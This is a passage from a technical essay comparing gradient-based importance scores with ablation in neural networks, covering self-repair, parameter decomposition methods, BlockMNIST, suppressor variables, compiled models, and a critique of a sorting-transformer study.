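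*The Hydra Effect* raises the same question about language models, whether responsibility belongs to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the parts that compensate after that layer is removed. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head that is perfectly repaired is irrelevant or "important yet compensated for". More measurements of the same kind won't settle this, because people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which column measures importance.

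### Removable to any degree and in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, build redundancy into their definition. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, and give each one an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. They then multiply each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1, chosen separately for each subcomponent. The importances are acceptable only if the model's output stays approximately the same for every choice of the r values. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. One with g = 0 must be removable to any degree, alone or together with any of the others.

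Checking infinitely many combinations is impossible, so the method trains small networks to predict the importances, g, tests random combinations, and penalises large importances. It replaced an earlier method that relied on gradients, which Bushnaq and colleagues say often approximate causal importance poorly.

Under the definition, the output of M = min(1, a + b) stays at 1 for every permitted combination only if the importances of a and b add up to at least 1, so a and b can't both be unimportant. Giving all the importance to a, all of it to b, or ½ to each would satisfy the definition. The choice among these depends on the penalty, which adds up g^p over the subcomponents. It is lowest for an even split if p is above 1 and for a single important component if p is below 1.

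The definition also doesn't distinguish active components from backups. Suppose a = 1 in the backup example, so that a supplies all of M and the backup supplies nothing. The output stays the same if a has an importance of 1, because then nothing can reduce a. It also stays the same if the backup has an importance of 1 and a has 0, because the backup replaces whatever a loses. The definition identifies components that are enough to produce the output, but they may not be the ones that produce it in the ordinary run.

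*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires that every subset of components containing the important ones be enough to reproduce the output. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removes all the candidates for unimportance together could classify both as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 5, so both are important under the paper's requirement. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives the same result, with values of 5 and −5.

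They argue for the stricter rule with a deliberately absurd decomposition that has a separate component for every input, each designed to reproduce the model's output on that input. This decomposition would pass a test that removes all the other components together, yet it would reveal nothing about how the model works. It would fail the stricter rule, which also requires the other components to be harmless when any combination of them is present.

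In practice the rule holds only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model and found that about 205 of its 9,972 active subcomponents had some importance at a typical token. They then searched for the most damaging way to weaken the rest. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions (0 if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Weakening some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore drastically change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they have no firm rule for how much is enough. They don't aim for complete robustness, because a search for the worst case can exploit random interference from parts the model barely uses.

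### Does self-repair vindicate the gradient?

Self-repair suggests a defence of gradient-based rankings. If a component has a large gradient but a small ablation effect, the ablation may be the misleading measurement, because it triggers compensation that doesn't occur in the intact run. *The Hydra Effect* suggests that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. In the example with a = 1.2, the gradient times the activation is 1.2, which is what a contributes in the intact run, while removing a gives an estimate of 0.2.

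The defence works for that example only because the backup is inactive. In Rushing and Nanda's example of P and N, the compensation is already under way, and the gradient gives the same 0.3x as ablation. Only the direct effect recovers P's own contribution of x. For the redundant pair, the gradient is zero and doesn't show what either component contributes.

It also supports using the gradient multiplied by the activation, not gradient magnitude. The inactive backup and a both have a gradient of 1, although the backup contributes nothing in the ordinary run.

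Self-repair usually hides only part of a component's importance. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is incomplete on average and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones often stay near the top of the ranking even when repair hides a large fraction of their effect. The risk of missing an important component is greater on narrow tasks, as with the name movers.

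The defence can be tested for each component by removing it while holding everything after it at its ordinary values, including the LayerNorm scale. If self-repair was hiding a direct contribution, this will reveal it. In the backup example, removing component *a* while holding the second term at zero has the full effect of 1.2. For a component with a constant output, mean ablation still has no effect, so the large gradient does not reflect a hidden contribution.

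## Tests where the important part is known by construction

Ablations can also mislead, so some researchers test importance scores on problems where they decide in advance what matters. They write the rule that generates the data, or set the model's weights, and then check whether the part they made important gets a high score.

When a rule generates the data, it fixes which inputs carry information about the target, but training decides which of them the model uses. Suppose x₁, x₂ and the target are equal in every example. The functions x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 10x₁ − 9x₂ all predict the target perfectly, and their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (10, −9). Each gradient is correct for its own function, but we can't tell from the rule which function a network has learned. A network may also use inputs it doesn't need, as Mozer and Smolensky's network did in the test where input A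 alone determined the output.

If a researcher sets a model's weights by hand or compiles them from a program, the computation is known exactly, but it may not resemble anything that training would produce. Networks trained on small, well-understood problems are products of training, but their computation is known with less certainty. Researchers can argue that such a network must work in a certain way, but the argument can be wrong.

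Most tests that generate data by a known rule score inputs, such as pixels, rather than components. The mathematics is the same, because a researcher can change an input and compute its gradient, as they can with an activation. But we cannot infer how often a failure occurs among attention heads from how often it occurs among pixels.

### BlockMNIST

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the assumption that inputs with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They built BlockMNIST, a dataset of images made of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

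Trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Neither this accuracy nor the rule used to construct the images proves that the networks ignored the null block, so Shah and colleagues tested this directly by setting all the block's pixels to zero. Almost every prediction stayed the same. Yet in ordinary networks, the gradients of the predicted class's logit were large in both blocks.

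Their explanation, which they call feature leakage, is that the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained networks on a version of the dataset where the digit was always at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and left the null block mostly blank.

They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified dataset. In the noise-free version, each example has ten inputs. One of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they proved that an optimal classifier exists whose loss gradient has the same size at all of the first five positions and is zero at the last five. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way when trained on this data.

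The sum f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ solves the same task. When x₁ = 1 and the rest are zero, the gradient is 1 at all five positions, but only x₁ matters by zero ablation, because setting the others to zero changes nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for the others, which agrees with the ablation. Premise 4 fails here, while premise 3 holds.

Activation patching gives a different answer. If a researcher replaces x₂ with its value from an example where x₂ = −1, the sum falls from 1 to 0, exactly as the gradient predicts. The second position contributes nothing to this prediction, but the model would respond to a signal there. Leakage is therefore an error about what the model used on this example and correct information about what could change its answer. (In BlockMNIST itself, the null block contains bright lines, so multiplying by the pixel values wouldn't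 automatically remove it from the map.)

#### Robust networks

Adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, gave different results. On BlockMNIST, they were as accurate as ordinary networks, but their gradients highlighted only the digit.

When Shah and colleagues trained a network on the ten-input data with attacks of size 0.35, its gradient picked out the one position that held the signal. This may be because training against such attacks penalises gradients at the empty positions. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.35 can move the sum by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which is enough to take it from 1 to −0.75 and flip the label. The output of a network that responds only at the position with the signal would move by just 0.35. Gradient magnitude can identify the inputs that one network uses but fail to do so for another, even when both have the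 same accuracy on the same data.

#### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues devised a test called DiffROAR for ordinary photographs, where nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses. They rank the pixels of each image by gradient magnitude and make two copies of the dataset. One copy keeps only the top k percent of each image's pixels, the other keeps only the bottom k percent, and both set the rest to zero. They then train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means the pixels with large gradients were more useful.

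For small fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive at every k below 100%. On pictures of clothing, gradients from the same kind of network did about as well as a random ranking at most values of k. For deeper image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when k was below 40%, so the pixels with small gradients were more useful than those with large ones. Gradients from adversarially trained networks did considerably better on all four datasets.

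DiffROAR gives weaker evidence than BlockMNIST because it measures how much a new network can learn about the label from certain pixels, and the original network may have relied on others. The new network might also learn from the outline of the blanked area. Still, the negative results are hard to reconcile with gradient magnitude being a noisy but basically sound ranking, since noise alone would only bring the difference towards zero.

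### Suppressor variables

An input can be useless on its own and still improve a prediction. Let s be a signal and n some unrelated noise, and suppose

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n, y = s

The model f = x₁ − x₂ predicts the target y perfectly. The input x₂ has no statistical relation to y, but the model needs it to remove the noise from x₁. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Assume that s and n each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

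| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient magnitude | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error after setting it to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Mean squared error after removing it and refitting the model | 1 | 0.5 |

The intact model's error is zero, so both interventions show that x₂ matters to the prediction, and only the covariance suggests otherwise. The gradient can also exaggerate the suppressor's role. If x₂ is recorded in different units, as 0.1n, the model's weight for it must be −10, and the gradient magnitude for x₂ becomes ten times that for x₁, while the errors in the last two rows stay the same.

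*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a diagnostic marker differs between them. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately if it uses the patient's sex, because it can subtract the normal level for that sex. A doctor who sees that sex has a high importance score may wrongly conclude that sex is associated with the disease.

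To prevent this mistake, Wilming and colleagues propose counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They tested a range of methods against this standard on 8 × 8 pixel images. The class signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right corners. A model can use the upper right corner to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the upper left, but by their definition any importance assigned to the upper right is an error.

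The test used linear classifiers trained on 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and they approached perfect accuracy at the highest strength. The gradient, which equals the weights in a linear model, assigned significant importance to the upper right corner. The best methods used covariance. For f = x₁ − x₂, the covariance with the model's output is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so a covariance-based score ignores the suppressor, x₂.

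The gradient did better in the benchmark than two methods that measure importance by shuffling one pixel's values across images and recording how much the errors increase, an intervention much like resample ablation. Both shuffling methods had a median score of around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also gave the lower left corner, which contains only signal, much less importance than the upper right, which contains only the distractor. Among the methods designed for neural networks, the gradient came just behind the two best when Wilming and colleagues scored images one at a time.

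The interventions' poor results suggest that the benchmark measures something other than what the model uses. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish features that influence the model from features related to the target, and they place the suppressor only in the first group.

#### Later suppressor tests

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for popular methods on a classification problem with two inputs. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score when the noise in the two inputs was correlated. This rules out poor training or too little data as the cause of the earlier result. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the idea to nonlinear problems, using images that contain tetrominoes (shapes made of four squares) at known locations. It uses three kinds of background, including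 correlated noise and natural images, to control whether suppressors are present.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists the gradient and integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. It adds that high importance for a protected attribute, such as race or sex, doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the attribute for prediction, because the model may only be removing variance related to it from other inputs. Even then, the attribute is causally important to the model's output, because changing it would change the prediction even if it provides no evidence about the target.

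The same distinction applies to components. Suppose one neuron computes x₁, another computes x₂, and the output is their difference. The second neuron's activation is uncorrelated with the right answer, so a researcher who ranks neurons by that correlation would consider the neuron safe to delete, but deleting it raises the error from 0 to 1. The suppressor benchmarks are a good reason not to treat a large gradient as evidence about the world, but they don't count against it as evidence about the prediction.

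### Which kind of importance?

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) compares definitions of importance by the conditions under which an input counts as irrelevant. Under different definitions, an input is irrelevant if the function does not depend on it, if it is unrelated to the target on its own, if it adds no information to what the other inputs provide, if it does not lower the best achievable error, or if changing it in the world would not change the target.

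The answers can differ for the same input. The first four rows of this table come from their synthetic data, and the last comes from applying their definitions to the suppressor x₂.

| Input | In the function | Related to the target | Adds information | Lowers the error | Causes the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of an input the function uses | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| One of two near-identical inputs that the function averages | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
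| Early link in a causal chain; the function uses only the last link | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One of two inputs whose signs the function multiplies | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A gradient depends only on the function and the point where it is computed, so it can be used to answer only the first question. A benchmark built on an answer to any of the other questions will count differences in definition as errors in the gradient.

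Raskutti and colleagues created ten kinds of dataset, each with eighteen inputs, twelve of them pure noise. For most methods, they used the true function as the model instead of training a network, so the model followed the same rule as the data, at least for the first question. On all ten kinds of dataset, integrated gradients identified the same inputs as permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values at a time. Both methods gave high scores to both inputs in each near-identical pair, although removing just one would barely worsen the best possible model's predictions.

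This agreement concerns integrated gradients. It doesn't extend to the ordinary gradient at one point, where a zero doesn't rule out an effect.

One of the synthetic functions contains the term −3 · sign(x₁) · sign(x₂), where the sign is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 the term is −3, and changing x₁ to −0.5 makes it +3. Yet the term's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Exact integrated gradients would also be zero, because there is no slope to add up. Raskutti and colleagues still report good results for integrated gradients on this function, presumably because their software estimates slopes over small steps, some of which cross the jump.

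The study tested the ordinary gradient only on a trained classifier of handwritten digits, using ten images of a zero. For the five images on which the classifier was most confident, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input were both almost zero at every pixel. Integrated gradients still produced clear maps. The important pixels aren't known here, but a blank map can't be right for a confident and correct prediction.

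### Decomposing small trained networks

The tests so far score inputs. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used gradients to score parts of a network's weights, in small networks where they had reason to expect particular parts. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), is the predecessor of the method described earlier that defines importance by how far a part can be removed.

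APD trains a set of components, each of which can include weights from every layer, towards three goals. The components should sum to the network's original weights, only a few should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple, which here means that its matrices have low rank and span few layers.

Gradients come in at the second goal. To find out which components an input needs, APD would ideally ablate every combination of them, which would take far too many forward passes. It uses a first-order estimate instead. If θ are the network's weights and P is one component, then removing P changes an output f by approximately

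−Σ (∂f/∂θᵢ) Pᵢ

This score is the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, a factor that gradient magnitude leaves out. The method takes one backward pass for each output of the network. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. A wrong score therefore causes the method to train the wrong components on that input.

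#### A worked example

One of the test networks learns to compress its inputs into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct them. It can do this because usually only a few inputs are active at a time. Its output is relu(WᵀWx + b), where x is the input, W is a weight matrix and b is a bias. Braun and colleagues argue that each column of W is a separate mechanism, because the network needs a column only when the corresponding input is active.

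The smallest version has two inputs and one hidden unit, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0 set by hand. For x = (0.5, 0), the hidden unit is 0.5 and the outputs are relu(0.5) = 0.5 and relu(−0.5) = 0, which match the input. By construction, only the first column of W contributes to the hidden unit's value and to the nonzero output.

Scaling the first column by t changes the first output to relu(0.5t²), because the network uses the column twice, once to compress the input and once to reconstruct it. The slope at t = 1 is 1, so the straight-line estimate of the effect of removing the column (t = 0) is a drop of 1 in the output. The actual drop is 0.5. For the second column, both the estimate and the true effect are zero.

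The gradient overstates the effect by a factor of two but still identifies the right column. That is enough for APD, which uses the scores only to choose which components to keep. Using gradient magnitude would also lead to the right choice here. Recovering the right parts in a network like this therefore isn't strong evidence that gradient estimates are accurate.

#### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues tested trained versions with 5 inputs and 2 hidden units, and with 40 inputs and 10 hidden units. They compared each column of W with the closest component. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.998 in the small version and 0.996 in the large one. But the components were too short, on average 0.893 and 0.935 times as long as the true columns. The result in the small version required taking the gradients from the decomposed model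 instead of the original one, a change that didn't help elsewhere.

A second network had to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + relu(x), with only 50 neurons. Each function was therefore spread over several neurons, and each neuron took part in several functions. APD found components that each corresponded to one function. To test these components, Braun and colleagues ablated half of them at a time. The error barely rose when they spared the components responsible for the active inputs, but rose a lot when the ablated half included them. Some components also contained part of a second function, and this was more common in a third network with its neurons spread over two layers.

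These results show that gradient scores can guide a search to roughly the right parts of a network. But APD worked only for a narrow range of settings, and the networks it was tested on contain no attention. That makes them easier cases, because in attention a saturated softmax can make the gradient understate the importance of queries and keys. Braun and colleagues say their scores would become unreliable when softmaxes saturate.

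#### Why the next method dropped gradient scores

Five months later, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the gradient scores with small networks trained to predict how much of each part could be removed. They argue that a systematic error in the scores would bias training on every input it affects. The new method recovered the columns of W almost perfectly, with cosine similarities of 1.000 and lengths 0.993 to 1.010 times the true lengths. It also succeeded on two kinds of network on which APD had failed or struggled: one with an extra matrix in the middle and one with three layers instead of two. In the networks with several layers, the results still depended on the random starting point.

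Bushnaq and colleagues made several other changes when they removed the gradient scores, so the removal may not explain all of this improvement. They no longer had to choose in advance how many components to keep. Every component received a training signal on every input, whereas previously only the top-scoring ones did. They dropped the penalty for complexity because they split each matrix into the simplest possible pieces from the start. They list these changes and the new importance scores as likely reasons for the improvement, but they don't test them separately.

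They blame two of APD's errors on something other than the gradient. They attribute the shortened components to the complexity penalty, which pushed all the weights towards zero, and a mistake in the second network to a poor choice of how many components to keep.

A cleaner test would change only one part of APD, replacing the gradient scores with scores measured by ablation. The developers tried something close to this in early versions, ablating the components one at a time, and noticed little difference. But they did this mostly on a single hand-coded network, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

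#### When the known answer changes

The mistake in the second network also shows that the known answer can be uncertain. One matrix feeds the network's neurons, and another carries their results to the output. APD divided the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function, and Braun and colleagues considered this correct. The later method treated the whole output matrix as a single mechanism that is active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues now believe the later result is right, and say they were originally unsure which answer to expect.

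The researchers designed the task, but the weights came from gradient descent. If gradient scores had pointed to a hundred separate output components, that result would have counted as a success when tested against the first answer and as a failure against the second.

### Compiled models

Compiling the weights avoids this problem. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The program is written in a language designed to describe what transformers can compute. Each head and MLP block in the transformer either has a role specified by the program or has no role.

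Compiled models have unusual weights, though, which affects their gradients. Suppose a program requires an attention head to read exactly one of two tokens. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 1, so the compiler has to separate the scores by a wide margin. With a difference of 20, the unwanted token gets a weight of about 0.000000002, and the saturation described earlier leaves practically no gradient at the head's query and key. Gradients would therefore look much less reliable on a benchmark that scores queries and keys separately than on one that scores whole heads, partly because of how the compiler sets the weights.

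The opposite error can occur with weights. A spare weight that the compiler has set to zero can have a large gradient even though removing it changes nothing, as in the earlier example of y = wx with w = 0.

InterpBench provides transformers trained by gradient descent to follow a given circuit, which is meant to make the weights more natural while keeping the important components known. The training procedure swaps activations between inputs and adjusts the weights until each swap has the effect that the circuit predicts. It also trains components outside the circuit to have no effect when swapped. Importance is therefore known only for this intervention, called activation patching, and only as accurately as the training succeeded. A component outside the circuit could still matter under zero ablation, because the training did not include replacing activations with zero.

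## The reversal and sorting experiment

Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort a sequence, then compared a gradient ranking of their components with a ranking by ablation. Because the weights were learned rather than set by hand, the components' true importance is unknown, and the ablation ranking has to serve as the reference. The data support the claim that, on sorting, gradient magnitude is a poor guide to the effect of removing one component. They don't support Ye's broader conclusion that gradients systematically overrate early layers and underrate late ones.

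### Networks, scores and labels

Each network has four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP block, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained the networks on sequences of 3 to 7 tokens and tested them on sequences of 8 to 11, with up to ten random seeds. A network can do well on the test only if what it learned carries over to longer sequences.

The gradient score is the size-adjusted norm of the weight gradient described earlier. To rank the components by causal importance, Ye applied zero and mean ablation to each one and recorded the drop in exact-match accuracy, the share of sequences the network got entirely right.

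Ye then labelled components by the difference between their two ranks. A "Hidden Hero" ranks much higher by ablation than by gradient, and a "Gradient Bloat" is the reverse.

Some components would get these labels even if the two rankings were unrelated. In two random orderings of 20 components, an average of six will be at least five places higher in the first than in the second, and another six will be at least five places lower. A component is also labeled a Hidden Hero only if ablating it does more damage than its gradient rank suggests, so the damage from ablating Hidden Heroes follows partly from the label's definition.

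Ye posted the preprint in February 2026 and revised it in May. The measure, the correlations for individual seeds and the explanation of the mismatch all changed between the versions, so their figures shouldn't be mixed. The results below are from the May version. The February version takes its theme from the LIT (Latent & Implicit Thinking) workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The workshop's *Call for papers* invited research on reasoning that a model doesn't write out. There seems to be no public record that the workshop reviewed or accepted the preprint, and no replication or published reply as of October 2026.

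### How far the correlation fell

The rank correlation between gradient and ablation was 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting, and in one sorting network it was −0.18. Ye calls the failure a "systematic inversion" of early and late layers.

A correlation of −0.18 in one network is weak evidence of inversion. StatsRef's *rank correlation* gives the variance of the correlation between two unrelated rankings of n items as 1/(n − 1), so the standard deviation for 20 components is 0.23. In a University of Washington table of critical values, the correlation must be above 0.450 or below −0.450 to be significant at the 5% level. The value of −0.18 correctly describes that network, but randomly shuffling its components would often produce a similar value.

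It doesn't show that the seed was unusual, either. If every sorting network had an underlying correlation of 0.27, about 3% of networks would still come out at −0.18 or lower by the usual normal approximation, so roughly one in four batches of ten networks would contain at least one.

By the same arithmetic, the averages are more convincing than the extremes. If 0.27 is an average over ten independent seeds, its spread from chance is 0.23/√10, or about 0.07, and 0.27 is nearly four times that. The gradient therefore retained some information about ablation effects on sorting. The fall from 0.72 to 0.27 is also too large for this kind of noise to explain if each average covers more than a few seeds.

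It is harder to say what caused the fall. Sorting may be more complex than reversal, but two tasks can't establish a trend with complexity, and these two differ in other ways. Reversing a sequence requires only the position of each token, while sorting also requires comparing the tokens' values. The networks may also have been at different stages of learning. Michel and colleagues pruned a small translation model at every epoch (pass through the training data). Their head score made little difference in the first two epochs. Performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original performance.

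The 0.27 should also be compared with how well ablation rankings agree with each other. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time on two different test sets and reported a correlation above 0.5 between the effects. For Ye's networks, a natural ceiling would be the correlation between zero and mean ablation, or between ablation effects on two halves of the test sequences. If removing many of the components barely changes accuracy, their order is mostly noise, and no score could match that order closely.

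### The layer pattern

In the sorting networks, gradient norms fall with depth. Early layers contain most of the Gradient Bloats, and late layers contain most of the Hidden Heroes. Ye interprets this as a mismatch between early layers that extract features and late layers that carry out the computation.

The fall in gradient norms could produce this pattern without any such division of labour. Suppose each layer has one component at each of five levels of importance, and the gradient ranks the five perfectly within every layer, but every component has a larger gradient than any component in the next layer. The table shows the resulting positions in the gradient ranking.

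| | Most important | Second | Third | Fourth | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Layer 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Layer 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Layer 4 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

The rank correlation over all 20 components is 0.25, close to the 0.27 that Ye found on sorting. The least important component in layer 1 ranks fifth by gradient, so it is a Gradient Bloat. The most important component in layer 4 ranks sixteenth, so it is a Hidden Hero. Yet someone using gradients to choose which component to delete from a given layer would choose correctly every time.

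Ye doesn't report rankings within layers, so the real networks might or might not resemble this example. Calculating the correlation within each layer would need no new training or ablation. If it were high, the main fault would be a difference in scale between layers, and the layer normalisation that Michel and colleagues used would remove most of it, though it would also hide any real difference in importance between layers. If the correlation within layers were also near 0.27, Ye's case would be much stronger.

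Differences in gradient size between layers can come from the architecture. LayerNorm, the step that rescales a transformer's internal vectors, can go after each attention or MLP block has added its output (Post-LN) or before the block reads its input (Pre-LN). According to *NormFormer* (2021), gradients tend to be larger in the later layers of Post-LN models and in the earlier layers of Pre-LN models. *NormFormer* adds three normalisation steps to each Pre-LN layer, which shrinks the early gradients and enlarges the late ones.

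*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) measured gradients before training, in models with six encoder and six decoder layers. In the MLP blocks, gradients grew with depth in the Post-LN model but were almost the same at every layer in the Pre-LN model. This result is compatible with the larger early-layer gradients found in Pre-LN models if those develop during training.

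We would therefore expect early Gradient Bloats in a Pre-LN network whatever its layers do. Training networks of both designs on the same two tasks would show whether the Bloats move to the late layers when the large gradients do. Changing the design may also change what the network learns, so a cleaner test would be to rescale a trained network's weights without changing its predictions.

### Removing each class

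Ye also removed all the components of a class together. Removing the Hidden Heroes lowered accuracy on the longer sequences by an average of 36.4 points, plus or minus 22.8. The size of the drop varied a great deal from one network to another. If 22.8 is a standard deviation across seeds, networks one standard deviation either side of the average lost about 14 and 59 points.

On sorting, where the gradient ranking is supposed to fail, removing the Hidden Heroes lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, while removing the Gradient Bloats lowered it by 25.4, the opposite of what the labels imply. Someone who pruned a sorting network by individual ablation effects would delete the Bloats first and lose nearly twice as much accuracy as someone who pruned it by gradient and deleted the Heroes first.

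This contradicts the description of Gradient Bloats as having "negligible functional impact". That description fits the results of removing them one at a time, but Ye's own joint ablations show that it is wrong for the group. The result doesn't prove that the gradient ranking is better, because the two classes may differ in size and in their mix of heads and MLP blocks.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets out what would make a comparison like this more convincing. It examines zero ablation of single heads in GPT-2 small and asks for three things:

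- The intervention must really isolate one head. A natural way to write the code zeroes part of the attention block's output after the output matrix has already mixed all the heads together, so it damages every head a little and removes none.
- The metric must be continuous and have room to move. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task, where accuracy can't fall any further, and 99.5% on a copying task.
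- The effect must exceed that of matched controls, on data that played no part in choosing the head.

A matched control for Ye's classes would be a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks from the same layers. Removing several components at once can disrupt a 20-component network regardless of what those components do, so some of the 25.4 points may come from removing that much of the network. Choosing the Heroes and Bloats on one set of sequences and ablating them on another would keep the labels from partly guaranteeing the result. Starting accuracy also matters. A network that starts at 50% can't lose more than 50 points, so a 25-point drop is a larger share of what it could lose than it would be for a network that starts at 100%.

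### The factor of fourteen

Ye explains the mismatch by "collective redundancy", meaning that when one Gradient Bloat is removed, others can compensate for the loss. The main evidence is that ablating them together did 14 times as much damage as expected from the individual ablations.

The calculation divides a joint loss of 43.8 points by 3.1, the average loss from removing one Gradient Bloat. But 3.1 is the predicted loss from removing only one component. If ten components did completely separate jobs and removing each one caused a loss of 3 points, removing all ten would cause a loss of 30, and the same calculation would give a factor of 10 with no redundancy.

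There were about 3.5 Gradient Bloats per seed. If their effects simply added up, removing them together would cause a loss of about 3.5 × 3.1 = 11 points. The actual loss was about 4 times that. The excess is still large and needs an explanation, but redundancy isn't the only possible one.

Exact-match accuracy can create an excess like this by itself. Suppose the correct token leads the next-highest token by 4 logits, and each of three heads contributes 1.5 logits to that lead. Removing one head reduces the lead to 2.5 and removing two reduces it to 1, so the answer stays correct. Removing all three puts the correct token 0.5 behind, and the answer becomes wrong. Accuracy therefore doesn't change when any one head is removed but is lost entirely when all three are, even though each removal lowers the logit difference by the same 1.5 and no head compensates for another.

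In that example, multiplying the gradient of the logit difference by the activation would give exactly the right value for each head, but the accuracy test would make all three look useless. Repeating Ye's joint ablations and measuring a logit difference would show how much of the fourfold excess remains.

Heads may also divide the work of sorting. Urdshals and Nasufi (2024), in *Structure Development in List Sorting Transformers*, studied a transformer with attention but no MLP blocks and found two kinds of specialisation late in training, which they call vocabulary-splitting and copy-suppression. Heads that overlap on some tokens and specialise on others, with redundancy that depends on the sequence, could fit Ye's results better than a complete split of the vocabulary. If one head handled half the possible tokens and nothing could replace it, removing it would spoil nearly every sequence,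 because 99.6% of random 8-token sequences contain at least one token from its half. The average loss of 3.1 points is far too small for that.

#### Does redundancy explain the large gradients?

If the Gradient Bloats are redundant, that would explain why removing one does little, but not why its gradient is large. Both gradients were zero in the earlier redundant pair. A redundant component's output can have a large gradient only if compensation starts late, as it did in the backup example.

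Ye's networks are small enough to test this directly. A researcher could reduce a Gradient Bloat's output in steps, say to 90%, 50% and 10% of its normal strength, and measure the loss each time. If compensation starts late, the loss should rise at first and then level off or fall. If the loss barely changes at 90%, then the gradient with respect to the component's output is small, and only the gradient for its weights is large. The mistake would then be using the weight-gradient norm, which can be large simply because the weights are small.

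It would also help to know which components compensate for each other. Each network has 190 pairs of components and 1,140 groups of three, few enough to ablate every one. Pairs whose joint effect greatly exceeds the sum of their separate effects would be candidates for redundancy. They might include Hidden Heroes, or components with neither label.

Results from Michel and colleagues' translation model show why such a search is needed. Most of the model's layers worked about as well with one attention head as with all sixteen. But when the researchers kept only the best head in the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which reads the source sentence, translation quality fell by 13.56 points from 36.05. Removing heads one at a time doesn't reveal whether a layer can lose most of them together.

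### What Ye did not test

Ye didn't test the gradient multiplied by the activation, which would have taken no extra passes. If the product ranked the sorting components well, that would be a reason to include the activation. If it also scored only 0.27, the straight-line estimate itself would be in doubt for these networks.

The omission matters for Ye's warning about pruning because neither of the methods cited as examples uses plain gradient magnitude. Michel and colleagues' head score includes the activation, and Han and colleagues' 2015 method doesn't use gradients to choose what to remove. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the 2015 method as deleting weights whose size is below a threshold. The survey also reports a later criticism, closer to Ye's point, that pruning by size can remove a weight before the loss of other weights has made it important.

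Ye tried activation patching on only one seed, which is too little to show whether the mismatch depends on ablation. Patching might suit these tasks well, since a researcher can swap two tokens in a sequence and see which components carry the change to the output. Which components count as Hidden Heroes could also depend on the intervention, because zero ablation removes a component's constant output, while such a patch leaves it in place.

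Ye trained each network from scratch on a single task. A pretrained language model has far more components, and most of them may be irrelevant to any one prompt. A gradient score could be useful there just by separating the few relevant heads from the hundreds of others, even if it ranked the relevant heads no better than it did in the sorting networks.

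## Agreement with interventions in trained networks

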